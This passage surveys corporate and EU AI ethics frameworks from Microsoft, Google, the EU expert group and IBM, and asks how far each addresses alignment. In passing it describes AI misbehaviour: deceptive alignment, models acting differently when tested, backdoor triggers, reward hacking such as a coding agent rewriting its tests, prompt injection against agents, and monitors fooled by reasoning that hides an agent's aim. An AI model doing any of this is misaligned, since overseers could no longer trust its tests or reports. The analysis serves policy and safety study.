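The goal closest to alignment research was human oversight and control, the fifth goal under accountability. Suppose a Microsoft team had to meet it while building software that plans a hospital's medicine deliveries and lets dispatchers overrule its plans.

Before development began, the team filled in an impact assessment and had to get every required approval from its reviewers. In the assessment, the team named the people who would run and oversee the system, here the dispatchers and their manager, and recorded each person's responsibilities.

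Next the team worked out what those people needed to do the job. They had to understand the system's intended uses, how to interact with it, how to interpret its behaviour, and when and how to override or interrupt it. They also had to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The dispatchers, for example, might need an alert when a route changes, the reason for the change and a button to cancel it. The team built such features wherever it could.

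The team then chose a way to measure whether oversight worked in realistic conditions, and set a threshold for release. For example, it might have 20 dispatchers use a nearly finished version, include a route that would deliver insulin too late, and require at least 18 of them to cancel that route within two minutes. If only 15 did, the team would miss its threshold and have to consult the reviewers named in the impact assessment. It would also have to consult the Office of Responsible AI if the product was a sensitive use, as this one surely would be. Together they would have to write a plan for "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed."

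That requirement did not explicitly oblige the team to delay the product. The team also had to update the impact assessment and have it reviewed before each new release stage, and the reviewers could presumably object then. Microsoft was stricter about fitness for purpose. If evidence showed that a system was unfit for an intended use, the team had to either stop advertising that use and tell its customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system.

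The test would have measured the dispatchers' alertness and the design of the screen. It relied on the software displaying its real plan and responding to the button. That was a safe assumption for most products in 2022, but it would fail for a deceptively aligned system.

### What the 2022 text contains on deception and goals

The words "deception" and "misaligned" do not appear in the 2022 Standard. "Alignment" appears once, in an instruction to plan for problems "in alignment with" another goal. The closest rule to one on deception was the third transparency goal, which required teams to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system that could pass for a person, and to label generated images, audio and video. The rule did not cover other false statements by an AI system.

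Microsoft came closer to addressing the problem of wrong goals. Teams had to document how well each model's output represented the concept it was meant to represent, and where it fell short. A team building a tool like COMPAS would have had to write down that an arrest is an imperfect proxy for a crime. The same gap between proxy and purpose makes reward hacking possible. Teams also had to record how far the model could be expected to generalise from its training and test data, but they were not required to look for signs that a system was pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

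Microsoft also brought back part of Nadella's idea of undoing harm. Teams had to plan for failures nobody had predicted and state how long it would take to roll back the entire system or turn off a feature everywhere. Such a plan would have been useful with Tay. Rolling back or turning off a misaligned system also works, as long as somebody notices the misalignment and the system cannot interfere.

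### The re-engineered Standard of 2026

The 2022 rules suited products with a settled purpose, such as speech recognisers, better than they suited generative AI. Microsoft first responded by adding to them. In 2023 it issued requirements for generative AI and also laid off an ethics team. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on matters such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer. It then rebuilt the Standard, and its third annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the result. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company checked the design against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

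The six principles stayed the same. The new Standard has a Developer Chapter for what Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it uses or offers to the public. The Developer Chapter distinguishes three layers of technology:

- models, such as the company's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1;
- platform services, on which customers build and run their own AI;
- applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

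Every layer has core requirements. The first is to "know" the technology by finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. If so, the team must also meet scenario requirements, which exist for frontier models, agents and sensitive interactions, among other cases. The requirements for sensitive interactions come from a new policy on chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. They are meant to keep people from becoming emotionally entangled with these chatbots. Microsoft can revise a scenario without rewriting the whole Standard.

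Agentic features can appear in any of the three layers, so agents do not have their own layer. Microsoft expects this arrangement to remain usable as agents become more autonomous. It also notes that agents' risks depend on how models, tools and permissions combine, and on how actions build on one another over time. Tests of a single model can miss risks that arise this way.

Microsoft applied the new process to Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Its agentic capabilities qualified it for a sensitive use review, although Microsoft's three listed criteria do not mention agents and are essentially unchanged since 2017. Reviewers and the company's red team, which attacks its products to find weaknesses, identified the main risks as users persuading the agent to bypass its safeguards, hidden instructions in the material it reads, harmful content, and poor accuracy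 and robustness. The product team tested for these and for whether the agent kept to its task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

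Microsoft's sensitive use review has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 came in the year to June 2026, and more than 30% of those involved agents or other autonomous features.

### Loss of control in the 2026 report

The 2026 transparency report contains the phrase "loss of control", which is a change from 2022. Microsoft writes that agentic capabilities can increase the risk of losing effective control, even during pre-release testing. It has updated its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy on highly capable models, to address this risk. The report does not contain the words "deception", "scheming" or "reward hacking".

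"Misaligned" and "misalignment" occur in three unrelated senses. The first refers to an image generator's "harmful or misaligned outputs", meaning pictures that break company policy. The second refers to cultural misalignment in agents, the subject of a research project. The third is much closer to the alignment problem and concerns Task Adherence, a tool Microsoft offers to developers. Before an agent acts, the tool examines the user's request and the agent's reasoning and proposed action, and flags anything premature, unintended or outside the task. The developer can then block the action or ask a person to review it.

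This would probably catch the bank's agent that tries to reduce bad debts by deleting the records, since deleting them is clearly not what the bank asked for. It would be less useful against an agent whose steps each look reasonable and whose stated reasoning leaves out its real aim. Microsoft gives no detection rate for either case.

The company has also extended its older rules about interruption. Its security requirements for agents now include "reliable shutdown mechanisms", and administrators can block or delete an agent. When Microsoft deploys another company's application, the people in charge must be able to override or halt it. The report does not discuss whether an agent might try to prevent people from stopping it.

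Two research projects in the report bear directly on deceptive alignment. In one, Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test. The models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical or without consequences. This is roughly the reverse of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves better during tests, but it undermines testing in the same way, because test results may not hold in real use.

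The other project concerned backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training and that a trigger phrase activates. The researchers found that part of the phrase can be enough, so "dep" may activate a backdoor whose trigger is "deploy". They used this finding to build a scanner that searches for likely triggers. A deceptively aligned model would also behave well until certain conditions arose, but nobody would have planted the behaviour, and it need not depend on a particular phrase, so a scanner for triggers might not detect it.

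The report describes both projects in a chapter on Microsoft's contributions to research, and Task Adherence in an account of tools for customers. It summarises the new Standard without reproducing its requirements, so it does not show whether Microsoft's own teams must test for either problem before a release.

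## Google's AI Principles, from Project Maven to the 2025 revision

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after a staff revolt over a military contract. Perhaps for that reason, they included a list of applications that the company would not pursue. Microsoft's principles, which began with its chief executive, had no such list. Google removed its list in February 2025.

### Project Maven

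Fortune (2026) describes Project Maven as a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of its targeting work. Google's contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, signed a letter of protest. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts it in *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel Maven. They also asked Google to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, and the company described the technology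 as non-offensive.

Nearly a dozen employees then resigned, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One of them had grown "less and less impressed" with how the company treated employees' concerns. Outside researchers published their own open letter, quoted by Fortune (2018), which also criticised similar contracts at Microsoft and Amazon. Google let the Maven contract expire, and Palantir took over the work.

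### Seven objectives and four exclusions

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the principles on 7 June 2018. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development." They began with seven objectives for AI applications:

1. benefit society;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias;
3. be built and tested for safety;
4. be accountable to people;
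5. build in privacy;
6. meet high standards of scientific excellence;
7. be available for uses that fit the other principles.

Microsoft's list also included bias, safety, accountability and privacy. Under the seventh objective, Google said it would consider how close a technology was to a harmful use, how unique it was, how widely people would use it, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one.

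Google also promised not to design or deploy four kinds of application:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so;
- surveillance technologies that break international norms;
- technologies meant for a purpose that conflicts with international law or human rights.

The employees had asked for much more. The exclusion for overall harm still allowed Google to go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", so Google could have argued that Maven's software was for labelling objects in video, even if an officer later used the labels to pick a target. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment,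 veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Irina Raicu, an ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), asked what responsibility developers have for a technology after they release it and someone finds another use for it. Google's four exclusions covered only what people do with AI, not a system that pursues an aim nobody gave it.

### "Best practices in AI safety research"

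The third objective came closer to alignment. Google promised "appropriately cautious" designs and said it would try to follow "best practices in AI safety research." It would also test systems in constrained environments and monitor them after release where it saw a need. Google wanted to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm," which is very close to what Amodei and colleagues had meant by an accident. Three of the six researchers had worked at Google Brain, so their paper may well have influenced the wording, but Google did not cite it.

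Microsoft's six principles do not mention safety research. In 2018, though, the field had few best practices for product teams. Amodei and colleagues had described open problems, and the Partnership on AI's working group on safety had first met only a month before Google published its principles. Testing in a constrained environment was sensible, but the CoinRun agents would have passed any such test that kept the coin in its usual place.

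Google did more on fairness. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning. Google researchers also introduced model cards in 2019, in a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, who left the company in a dispute the following year. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and gives its intended uses, training data and performance, including performance for different demographic groups and conditions. The proposed fields did not include what goal a model had learned.

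### The 2019 council and the internal reviews

In late March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on difficult questions about AI. Employees campaigned against one of the members, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. *Google's principles on AI* (greentfrapp, 2019), a blogger's notes from that June, calls the episode an "ethics board disaster". The reviewers Google has described since then are its own staff, although they consult outsiders.

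Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) explains how the reviews work. Researchers and outside experts identify risks, which Google arranges in a taxonomy covering safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. A product team uses the taxonomy to see which risks matter for its launch, then has to meet requirements that depend on the product and its users. An application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to show where the content came from, such as Google's SynthID watermark, and an application for children may need parental controls. Executives examine the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch, and further checks follow the release.

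AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, received one of the more thorough reviews. Because the model might help someone make a biological weapon, Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology and national security during AlphaFold's development. A council of senior staff reviewed an assessment that compared the model with tools already available. Google released the model in May 2024. NotebookLM, a research and writing assistant, received a lighter review. Fifty testers kept diaries of their experiences, then Google opened a waiting list in the United States and later expanded access to more than 200 countries and territories.

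By this time there was a real link to alignment research, mostly in Google's research programme. The 2025 report listed 19 recent Google publications. One was about scalable oversight, one of the five problems described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), and two were about sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding recognisable concepts inside a model.

Google also tested its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for persuasion, offensive hacking and "self-proliferation", the ability to spread copies of itself. Such tests measure whether a model is capable of doing something dangerous. Alignment researchers also want to know how likely it is to do so, but Google described no launch requirement covering that likelihood.

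Google's 2025 report does not name any project that its reviewers refused. The known cases come from former employees and journalists. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the 2018 principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for building voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had already advanced. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed an internal ethics review had preceded the withdrawal.

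### The revision of February 2025

Google had removed the exclusion of weapons from its principles a year before it left the drone contest. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles under three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". The table compares the full text of the new version, Google's *AI Principles*, with the old one.

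| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | The same test |
| Unfair bias | A separate objective, naming race, gender, income and other characteristics | A phrase in a sentence about testing and safeguards |
| Safety research | Try to develop systems according to its best practices | Invest in it and share the lessons |
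| Human control | AI technologies subject to "appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback |
| Weapons and surveillance | On the list of exclusions | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | One of the things that oversight should serve |

The wording on safety research changed subtly, from instructions for building a system in 2018 to a description of what Google funds in 2025. A company can fund excellent safety research without applying it to a particular product. The new version does say that human oversight should help "to align with user goals", which is alignment in the narrow sense of doing what the user wants.

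Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that replaced the company's promises on weapons and surveillance with new principles, also presented an update to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's separate rules for its most capable models. Among its additions was "Deceptive Alignment Risk", which Hassabis and Manyika described in the post as the risk of "an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control." Deceptive alignment is one of the hardest problems in alignment, but the new principles do not mention it.

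Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the revision. AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks that companies could share. There was also a global competition to lead in AI, which they believed democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security."

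These are reasons to work with governments, including their armed forces, but they do not explain why Google should give up its promise on surveillance that violates international norms. The post did not mention that Google had removed the exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the post, according to Fortune (2025), which also noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. In a letter to Google published by his office, Senator Markey called the new language on responsible development vague.

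Turner, a safety researcher who worked at Google DeepMind, objected to replacing exclusions with a weighing of benefits and harms. He sees a principle as a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. He also disputed Hassabis's assurance to staff that "nothing's changed about our principles."

Hassabis had a point, because the test of benefits against risks dates from 2018. But the 2018 exclusions for weapons and surveillance applied regardless of that test. An employee who opposed a weapons project could cite those exclusions then, but now has to persuade a reviewer that the project's harms are too great.

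### The classified contract of 2026

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". About 600 employees had just signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google confirmed the agreement on the same day that The Next Web reported the withdrawal from the drone contest.

The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The Next Web called this wording advisory. The government can also ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings, and Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google replied that providing its commercial models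 on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security, and that it still believed AI should not be used for those two purposes without human oversight.

The two decisions are less contradictory than they look. In the 2025 post, Google had said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology, much as it had under the seventh objective in 2018. Voice controls for drone swarms are custom military technology, unlike access to Gemini. But a general-purpose model can help with much of the work that a custom one would do, which weakens the distinction.

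The contract also undermines a part of the 2018 safety objective that would have mattered for alignment. Google had said it would monitor systems after release in appropriate cases, but Google cannot see what people ask Gemini on a classified network or what they do with the answers. If a model behaved differently there than it did in tests, Google would depend on the Pentagon to notice and report it.

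Turner had tried to get Google to accept firmer terms. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-member review body that would privately advise Pichai and the company's chief scientist on contracts. Pichai and the chief scientist could overrule the body, but a yearly report to Google's AI employees would have to disclose when they did. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, he never got an assessment, and he resigned after Google signed.

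Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasted her with researchers who had quit other AI jobs for fear that AI might turn against humanity. Turner does not clearly fit either description, since he worked on safety but left over weapons and surveillance.

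### Misaligned models in the 2026 progress report

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, directly mentions misaligned and deceptive AI, which the previous year's report did not. The passage summarises an April 2025 research paper on building artificial general intelligence safely. The researchers analysed risks including "AI systems becoming misaligned and deceiving human users." As one remedy, they considered using AI to help people maintain oversight, which is another example of scalable oversight.

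Elsewhere in the report, alignment usually means something simpler. Google trains its models to be "aligned with our content safety policies", for example, so that they refuse to produce certain material. It has also built a "User Alignment Critic" for the version of Chrome in which Gemini can carry out tasks on websites. This separate model checks each action Gemini proposes and vetoes any that do not match what the user intended. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, the Critic should block the payment. The user must also confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

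The Critic resembles Microsoft's Task Adherence tool and probably shares its main limitation. Google does not report how often the Critic makes mistakes.

Google also plans to continue research with the UK AI Security Institute on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This could help detect deception if that reasoning reveals the model's plans. For Gemini 3, its main model at the time, Google reports progress against sycophancy, hidden instructions and misuse for cyberattacks, but gives no result for deceptive alignment.

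Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, and other reviewers handle the applications built on them. An AGI Futures Council advises on longer-term risks, including technical safety. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, so it does not replace the external council of 2019. Google published the report a week after leaving the drone contest and included no example of a project its reviewers had rejected.

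## The European guidelines and the origin of the common categories

Microsoft and Google drew up their principles for different reasons, but the two lists cover largely the same values. So do most of the lists that governments, universities and charities wrote in the same years. Much of the resemblance exists because the writers borrowed from medical ethics, data protection and human rights law, and read and summarised one another's lists.

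### Medicine, databases and human rights

In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which organised the subject around four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. Under these principles, a doctor who wants to try a new drug on patients must obtain their informed consent, keep the risks low, have good reason to expect a benefit, and not recruit only people who are too poor to refuse. None of the four always outranks the others, so when they conflict the doctor has to weigh them in the case at hand.

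Privacy, security, transparency and accountability have a different source. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US government proposed a code of "fair information practices" for computerised records. The code would have banned secret systems of personal records and let people find out what their records contained, correct them, and stop an organisation from using them for a new purpose without consent. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published eight similar principles, including security, openness and accountability. Modern privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, build on these ideas.

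Human rights law contributed dignity and the ban on discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains both and also makes the protection of personal data a right.

A drug or a database has no aims, so the rules in these traditions did not have to cover a tool with the wrong goal. They apply to people and institutions, such as the doctor, the record keeper and the state. If these behave well and the tool works, few concerns remain.

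### AI4People and explicability

In 2018 a European project called AI4People tried to reduce the growing number of AI principles to a few. Its 13 authors, led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, compared six documents, including the Asilomar Principles, the Partnership on AI's tenets and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, by Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019), reports that the six documents contained 47 principles and that most fitted under Beauchamp and Childress's four principles.

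Floridi and Cowls grouped the principles that did not fit under a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They argued that the other four depend on it, because people cannot judge whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, sensibly hand it a decision without knowing how it would decide, or get justice if nobody is accountable.

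The synthesis kept concerns of alignment researchers, but a reader who copied only its five headings would miss them. It included Asilomar's warning about AI systems that improve themselves under non-maleficence, next to privacy and security. Under autonomy, Floridi and Cowls wanted people to choose which decisions to delegate and to be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. This is close to what alignment researchers call corrigibility, although they also worry about systems that might resist being switched off, which an autopilot does not do.

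### The Commission's expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked the 52 members to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Members from lobbying associations brought the total to 26, half the group. They counted only four experts in ethics. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an AI specialist in the group.

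Some members of the group took long-term risks seriously, including Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference. Floridi, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and IBM's Francesca Rossi, who were also members, had co-written the AI4People paper.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took the five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) from AI4People and credited the project. The group also gave the principles a legal basis. It started from a fundamental right, derived an ethical principle from it, and then looked for a more concrete value that would put the principle into practice. In its example, the right is respect for human dignity. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. They need enough information to choose freely, so the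 value is informed consent. The group admitted that the order is not always so neat, and that there is no set way to settle conflicts between principles.

In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group dropped beneficence and kept four principles. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* lists these as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group also reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven. The table matches the two sets of requirements by subject.

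| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
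| Accountability | Accountability |

Apart from the sixth, these subjects are much the same as those on Microsoft's list. The guidelines give human oversight a more prominent place, though, and the final text describes three forms of it. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs, and a human "in command" decides whether and when to use the system.

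The draft also came close to the problem of scalable oversight, where people cannot check a system's work often enough. The group wanted systems to "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser." It did not explain how a developer could ensure this, which nobody knew how to do in 2018.

### Red lines and long-term concerns

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, they held several workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are.

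All four subjects were in the December draft, but under the milder heading of "critical concerns". The group said it had not agreed on how worrying they were and asked the public for comments. Some of the wording was still firm. For example, the group wrote that a human "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

The April text kept the concerns but did not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the industry members. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl were both unhappy with the result, so their accounts give only one side. Metzinger's complaint that nothing in the guidelines is non-negotiable is too strong, since the final text treats some rights, such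 as human dignity, as absolute and not open to trade-offs.

The draft's fifth concern was about the longer term, and the group called this passage "highly controversial". Its examples were conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The members thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful, and recommended spending money on reducing the uncertainty.

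In a footnote to this passage, the group described the alignment problem. It wrote that a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guarantees that its goals will survive self-improvement. The group added that this does not apply to current AI, and explained in the main text that engineers must "precisely specify" the targets of current systems. But that was already difficult, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had illustrated with a cleaning robot that did not improve itself.

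By April, the long-term section had shrunk to a short passage that called for regular assessments of the subject, though Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had disappeared completely. The examples had moved to a footnote, which noted that many people considered them unrealistic. The explanation of how a system could lose alignment with human values was removed.

Academics, rather than industry, seem to have been the main opponents of including long-term concerns. According to Klöver and Fanta, Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw from the group if those concerns stayed in. Floridi had argued in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that fear of them distracted people from real problems. He had some connection to industry, having just agreed to join the external council that Google dissolved that April, but he had held this view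 for years. The dispute over long-term risks was among ethicists, while the dispute over red lines was about how far to restrict companies.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger published his objections in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as soon as the guidelines came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reprints parts of the article. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. More broadly, he accused companies of organising and encouraging ethics debates to buy time, distract the public and delay regulation. He told journalists that politicians did the same. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he wanted universities to take the debate back from industry.

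Wagner (2018) had already made this accusation in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, arguing that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to law. Metzinger could add what he had seen from inside the expert group, and the group's timetable gave his account some support. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but Klöver and Fanta reported that it had suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time.

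In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) agreed with Metzinger, quoting his view that the legal basis was excellent and the abstract principles acceptable, but that the real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed." The two had worked together on text for the guidelines that did not make it into the final version.

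Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that a bad company with reliable AI would do bad things more effectively. This is a fair criticism of a checklist for a credit-scoring program, but it is less convincing for a system that could mislead its operators, because people would then have reason to ask whether the system itself deserves trust. Such systems are much closer to those described in the passage that Metzinger wanted to keep.

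There are several replies to the charge. The group wrote in the draft that the guidelines were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, thought that basing the principles on human rights gave them force even though they were voluntary, because the EU's Charter already protects those rights. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* against dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it.

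Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, take a position between the two sides. They describe "trustworthy AI" as an empty signifier, a term whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different demands can unite behind it. The final guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, which offers something to lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Stamboliev and Christiaens think this vagueness was useful because it created a coalition for regulation, and they regard the guidelines as the political forerunner of later EU laws. But they find that industry's demands took priority over ethics within the coalition.

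Later events partly support both sides. After the Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. But in 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, whose preamble refers to the group's seven requirements. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places, and requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. It does not cover military AI, so binding law now deals, at least partly, with three of the four red lines. If companies were using the guidelines to prevent regulation, they failed, although the law took another five years.

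### The 2020 self-assessment list

The April guidelines ended with a list of questions for developers. From June to December 2019 organisations tried it out and reported on it through a survey, interviews and an online forum, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group published the revised version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, in the form of a document and a prototype web tool. It arranges the questions under the seven requirements. In shortened form, they include these:

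- Could users come to rely on the system too much?
- Have the people who oversee the system had training in how to do so?
- Is there a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?
- Do you have procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, both in the data and in the design of the algorithm?
- If the system keeps learning during use, have you considered that it might find new or unusual ways to score well on its objective function?

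The last question describes reward hacking, one of the few problems from alignment research to appear on a general checklist. ALTAI applies this question only to systems that continue to learn after release, but a system can also learn to cheat during its original training. If a coding agent learned to rewrite its tests before release and then stopped learning, its developers could answer that the question does not apply to them.

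The stop button question has much the same gap as Microsoft's oversight test. A team can truthfully answer yes if the button worked when somebody tried it, even if the system's behavior makes people less likely to press it.

ALTAI is a self-assessment by developers, and nobody has to check their answers. It also sets no numerical targets, and in that respect it is looser than Microsoft's 2022 Standard.

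### Counting the principles

By 2019 there were so many lists that researchers began to study them as a group. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents by searching the web systematically and following references from one document to another, then coded each for the ethical principles it contained. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) grouped the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Thilo Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines, with particular attention to what they left out.

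| Survey | Documents | Most common themes | Control and long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency (73), fairness and justice (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47) | No separate category; safety counted under non-maleficence |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness (100%), privacy (97%), accountability (97%), transparency (94%) | Human control of technology (69%); long-term effects (33%) |
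| Hagendorff | 22 | Privacy (18), fairness (18), accountability (17) | Oversight, control or auditing (12); dangerous general AI discussed rarely or not at all |

The three surveys agree on the most common themes, but their findings are not independent, because many of the same documents, such as the Asilomar Principles, are in all of them. One of the survey researchers, Vayena, also co-wrote the AI4People paper.

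The 69% figure for human control is less encouraging for alignment than it looks, because Fjeld and colleagues used the theme mainly for principles that keep important decisions subject to human review. A rule that lets rejected loan applicants ask for a person to look at their case would count. Such a rule is valuable, but it has little to do with whether people can correct an AI system that is pursuing the wrong goal. "Long-term effects" is similarly broad, covering any attention to a technology's distant consequences.

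Hagendorff's explanation for the pattern was that accountability, privacy and fairness are among the easiest values to express mathematically, so engineers can offer technical solutions for them. This fits the history of COMPAS and of Microsoft's Standard, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because transparency and accountability were on lists about databases long before anyone had a technical measure of either for machine learning.

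Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents agree less than the counts suggest, because they differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that borrowing the principles from medicine makes this worse. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long professional traditions and tested ways of applying principles, and can lose their licence. AI developers had none of this to the same degree, so the same four principles constrained them much less.

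Daniel Schiff and colleagues (2021) compared types of organisation in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*. They took 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019, and recorded how many of 25 ethical topics each one covered and in what depth. Companies covered fewer topics than governments and nonprofits, said less about law and regulation, and involved fewer outsiders in the writing. None of these main findings is about long-term risk, but they suggest that a topic without an obvious product team responsible for it was more likely to appear on a government's or nonprofit's list than on a company's.

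### IBM's "value alignment"

IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a handbook for the company's designers and developers, does include alignment among its five areas of focus: accountability, value alignment, explainability, fairness and user data rights. Francesca Rossi, who had signed the Puerto Rico letter, co-wrote the handbook, which may explain why it uses the term.

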